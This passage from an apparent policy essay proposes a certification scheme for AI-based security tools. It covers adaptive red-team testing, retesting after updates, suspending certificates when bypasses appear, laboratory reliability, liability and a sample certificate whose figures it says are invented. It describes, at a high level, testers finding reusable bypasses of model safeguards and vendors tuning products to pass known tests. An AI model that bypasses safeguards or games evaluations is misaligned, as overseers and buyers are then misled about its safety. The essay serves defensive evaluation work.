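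The scheme can limit the worst damage from wrong isolations, even though the damage varies too much between machines to calculate for every buyer. For example, it could require that the tool never isolate a machine on the customer's protected list, and that it stop after 20 isolations in an hour. Vendors should enforce these limits with ordinary code that the AI model can't override, because a laboratory can check such code much more thoroughly than a model. The testers should also try to provoke false isolations, since an attacker may want to shut down a company's machines.

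Wrongly ignoring a threat can be as harmful as wrongly acting on one. In March 2023, security products flagged a desktop app from 3CX, a business phone company, that attackers had tampered with. Some customers assumed the alerts were false because the app came from a trusted supplier. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. A test for triage agents should therefore include alerts about malicious software that seems to come from a reputable source, and report separately how many of those alerts the agent closed.

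### Access to the product's internals

Testers with access to the code and the model find weaknesses faster, which partly makes up for having only weeks when real attackers may have years. Access also helps them tell whether an attack failed because the product is strong or because their attack software is broken. The certificate should report results with and without this access separately, because few criminals have it.

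Vendors reasonably worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that testers could work on the vendor's premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. They also say the vendor shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or keep the test inputs and train on them.

Some vendors will still refuse access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) handles this by making "inadequate access" one of its four ratings. The whole system gets this rating if there is even one stage of its development that assessors can't rate for lack of access. A security scheme could do the same at Level 3. Otherwise a vendor could hide the weakest part of its product and get a certificate for the rest.

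### Products that change every week

A vendor can't wait for a full laboratory test after every update, so the retest has to depend on the size of the change:

| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| New entries on a list of known threats | The vendor logs the change |
| Routine retraining of the same model | The fixed test runs automatically before release |
| New type of model, new default threshold or new source of input | The laboratory repeats the fixed test, and its testers attack the changed part |
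| New language model underneath an agent | The laboratory repeats the whole test |
| New power, such as disabling user accounts | The certificate doesn't cover the new power until the laboratory has tested it |

Each result should be compared with that of the version that originally passed, because small losses add up. If every weekly update lowered the detection rate by 0.2 percentage points, no single update would look alarming, but the product would lose about 10 points in a year.

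The automatic test should also cover everything, even if the update fixes only one weakness. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the ten reusable bypasses that the expert attacks had found for biology were gone. But in each of the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

Brundage and colleagues call this general approach "live certification". A certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and settings, and its status changes when any of them changes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. The table is a guess at an answer, and the people running a scheme would have to adjust it after seeing which updates weaken products.

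A certificate needs an expiry date even if the product doesn't change, because attacks improve. Twelve months seems reasonable for Level 2, with a shorter period for products that attackers have just started to study closely.

### When someone finds a bypass later

A scheme should suspend a certificate when someone demonstrates a reusable bypass that took less effort than the certificate claims. Suspending it quickly matters a great deal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates attackers who progress slowly under the safeguards until a bypass becomes public, then continue from that point as if the safeguards weren't there.

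As a simplified example, suppose a product's customers face 100 attempted intrusions a month and the product stops 95 of them. If every attacker has a working bypass for ten days of the month, about 37 intrusions succeed instead of five.

Anyone who finds a bypass should be able to report it to the vendor and the laboratory without fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for such good-faith research. The laboratory would confirm the bypass, and the vendor would have a fixed time to repair it. The public register would then show the date, the effort involved and whether the repair worked.

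Announcing a suspension before the repair is ready warns customers, but it also tells attackers that a weakness exists. For most products, it is probably better to keep the suspension private for a short time, unless criminals are already using the bypass. The repair can also reveal the weakness. According to *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, a talk at a 2026 conference on certification, attackers can use AI to compare the old and repaired versions of a program within minutes. Vendors therefore need to get repairs to all their customers quickly, which is easier for a guardrail that runs in the cloud than for software on a factory's computers.

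### The Talos proposal

On 1 December 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a paper proposing "continuous independent assurance", which combines adaptive testing with repeatable evidence. Liles (2026) introduces the proposal in *The times, they are a-changing*, arguing that independent evaluation matters more now that AI agents have lowered the skill and effort attacks require. Evaluators would assess how well products work in realistic customer environments, how fast they contain attacks, and whether repairs work.

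Adaptive testing and repeatability conflict to some extent, because adaptive testers do something different each time. A laboratory can make a product's failure repeatable by recording everything its testers did, so that another laboratory can replay the successful attack on the same version of the product. Replaying unsuccessful attacks is much less useful, because it doesn't show that a second team devising its own attacks would also have failed.

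Liles says research is still needed on what works and what it costs to sustain. To help answer the first question, researchers could randomly assign similar products to yearly or continuous testing, then have a separate team attack all of them after a year. If the continuously tested products didn't take longer to beat, the extra testing would be hard to justify.

At $150 an hour, two testers who each spend five days a month on one product would cost $144,000 a year, compared with $120,000 for ten testers once a year. Continuous testing would find new weaknesses sooner, but two people would bring fewer independent ideas than ten.

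Cisco has an interest in the outcome. It sells firewalls and endpoint products, and Liles explains in Cisco Talos' *Ryan Liles master of technical diplomacy* that his main job is to help get Cisco's products tested by outsiders. Cisco also sells AI Defense, which includes automated red-teaming. Chang and Varakantam (2026) announce in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the product will use one of Anthropic's models for this work. A large company like Cisco can also afford continuous testing more easily than its smaller rivals. Cisco's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and someone whose job is arranging tests knows their practical problems well. But vendors shouldn't be the only ones to decide what the tests include.

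### Can buyers trust the laboratory?

A laboratory that tests poorly makes products look more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Evaluators* showed how much the choice of attack software can affect results, and a laboratory using a poor version might never notice. Scoring can also go wrong. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human-labelled responses and found that it missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology.

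A scheme could test its laboratories by sending them products with known weaknesses. If a laboratory can't find a weakness that three others found within 20 hours, the scheme shouldn't put much weight on that laboratory's clean results. Laboratories could also test the same product and compare results. Government institutes from several countries already do this for AI agents, and AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third round that covers fraud and cybersecurity, among other risks. Methods are still developing. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the objectives of the EU-funded project Sec4AI4Sec include certification methods for AI components and benchmarks for AI-driven security tools.

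### Who pays, and who is liable

If a vendor tests its own product, buyers will suspect marketing. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017), a malware conference paper, notes that a test commissioned from a third party therefore seems more trustworthy. But the third party still depends on the vendor for its next contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want auditors to be paid the same whatever they find, and not to rely heavily on any one client. Other fields usually limit a single client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's income.

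In a better arrangement, vendors would pay a standard fee into a common fund and the scheme would choose the laboratory. Vendors would still pay for testing, but they couldn't choose a more lenient laboratory. Insurers and large buyers could also contribute, since they would benefit from the results.

A certification scheme would also need to divide liability between laboratories and vendors. Making laboratories pay for every intrusion that a certified product missed would discourage them from offering certificates, while exempting them entirely would let them cut corners safely. It makes more sense for the laboratory to be liable for careless testing, and the vendor for hiding a change to the product or misquoting the certificate. Courts have held certifiers responsible before, as in 2021, when a Paris appeal court found the German company TÜV Rheinland negligent in its oversight of a breast-implant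 maker that had secretly used industrial silicone. Judges can decide such cases more easily if the scheme specifies what a careful test involves.

### Keeping attacks secret without hiding the evidence

The scheme can limit the harm from publishing attacks by giving different people different amounts of detail. FAR.AI published its method and results but removed operational details. It gave the full version to the companies it tested, and offers it to governments, AI safety institutes and established researchers on request.

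A certification scheme could add two safeguards. Before testing starts, the laboratory would register its measures and pass marks so it couldn't change them after seeing the results. Afterwards, a second laboratory would get the complete records for a random sample of products and repeat part of the work. Buyers would still have to trust the two laboratories, which is safer than trusting one.

### A sample certificate

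This is how a one-page certificate might look for an imaginary product. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Exact version and settings | Example Isolator 4.2 for Windows laptops, default settings |
| Action covered | Each automatic action listed | Disconnecting a laptop from the network without approval |
| Attacker | Level 2 | Has taken over one laptop; can buy the product and practise on it; hasn't seen its code |
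| Known attacks | At least 95% isolated before the attacker reaches a second machine | 1,930 of 2,000 (96.5%) |
| Weakest of 40 attack groups | At least 70% | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Adaptive test, ten testers with 80 hours each | No reusable bypass within 20 hours | Four testers found one, the fastest after 31 hours |
| False isolations | Below one in 100,000 harmless events, with 95% confidence | 3 in 1,200,000; upper bound about one in 155,000 |
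| Isolations provoked by testers | No more than 20 an hour | Stopped at 20 in every attempt |
| Machines on the protected list | None isolated | 0 in 600 attempts; upper bound 0.5% |
| Not tested | Full list | Servers, cloud accounts, stolen administrator passwords, tampering with training data |
| Earlier attempts | All disclosed | Version 4.1 failed on false isolations |
| Validity | 12 months | From 1 March 2027; suspended if anyone shows a reusable bypass that takes under 20 hours |
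| Payment | Common fund | The scheme chose the laboratory |

A product can pass even if four of ten testers beat it, because a certificate that allowed no successes would mostly reward vendors whose testers gave up early. With only ten testers, the chance that a similar tester would succeed within 80 hours could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The fastest success, which took 31 hours, is probably more useful to buyers, who can ask whether their company would notice an attack lasting that long. However, an attacker can do all the practising on another copy of the product, where the company wouldn't see it.

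### Objections to certifying these tools

Critics could reasonably fear that certificates would give buyers false assurance. Buyers already read too much into certificates for simpler products, and many will see the logo and ignore the list of what nobody tested. The scheme can forbid vendors to use the logo without the level and expiry date, but it can't make buyers read the certificate. Whether certificates do more harm than good depends on what buyers would rely on otherwise. Buyers now often rely on advertisements for "100% prevention", and the sample certificate would be a clear improvement on those. It would be harmful if a company used it as a reason to stop monitoring its network or making backups.

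Vendors will also tune their products for the test. Learning to stop 2,000 realistic attacks improves a product, but tuning becomes a problem when the product recognises those particular attacks and fails on similar ones. The laboratory can measure this by keeping half of the fixed set secret. If a product stops 97% of the published attacks and 70% of the secret ones, the certificate should use the lower figure. Tuning for the ten human testers is much harder, because nobody knows in advance what they will try.

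Cost is a more serious objection. A $120,000 test is about 0.01% of annual revenue for a vendor that earns $1 billion, but 4% for one that earns $3 million. If large buyers accepted only Level 2 products, some good small vendors would disappear. Fees that rise with revenue would help, and so would a cheap, automated Level 1. A scheme could also let small vendors that use the same underlying model share a test, though each would still need its own tests for false positives and harmful actions. Small vendors would still be at some disadvantage, which regulators should consider before making certificates compulsory.

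Others argue that any standard written now would be premature. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that frameworks designed for today's systems may become obsolete as new capabilities and attacks appear. Certification specialists have similar doubts about their own methods. *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), presented at the same conference, asks whether the current way of certifying products still makes sense.

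This is a good argument against writing a list of attacks or a pass mark into law, but a much weaker one against a voluntary scheme that revises its tests every year. *AI Security Priorities* itself calls for assessment protocols, because organisations have many frameworks but few practical ways to check compliance. Waiting for the technology to settle could also delay certification indefinitely.

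A certification scheme for security tools could start with a minimum standard before anyone knows how much robustness is enough. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, for example, covers known attacks that some developers already resist. Failing it shows that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but passing doesn't guarantee security. A similar minimum for security tools would identify the weakest products without endorsing the rest.

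#### Results without a pass mark

The scheme could also publish results without setting a pass mark. Every vendor would report the same measures from the same kind of test, and buyers would apply their own limits. A hospital might reject a product that falsely isolates one machine a month, while a software company might accept ten in return for better detection. The scheme would not have to justify a single threshold, such as 95%, for both. Buyers seem to want this kind of information. In interviews for *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020), around two thirds of participants proposed independent, transparent assessment as the way to help customers judge what security products can do.

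The danger is that vendors will interpret the results for buyers, as they have with MITRE's evaluations. Small organisations would have the most trouble because they often have nobody who can judge whether 31 hours is good.

It is still better to publish results before setting pass marks. Laboratories would learn which measures give similar results when repeated, and which ones predict the bypasses that people find later. Regulators and large buyers could then set pass marks for particular uses, based on what real products achieve. To prevent the problems MITRE has had, whoever runs the scheme should write the one-page summary and require vendors to publish it in full, including the rows where they did badly.
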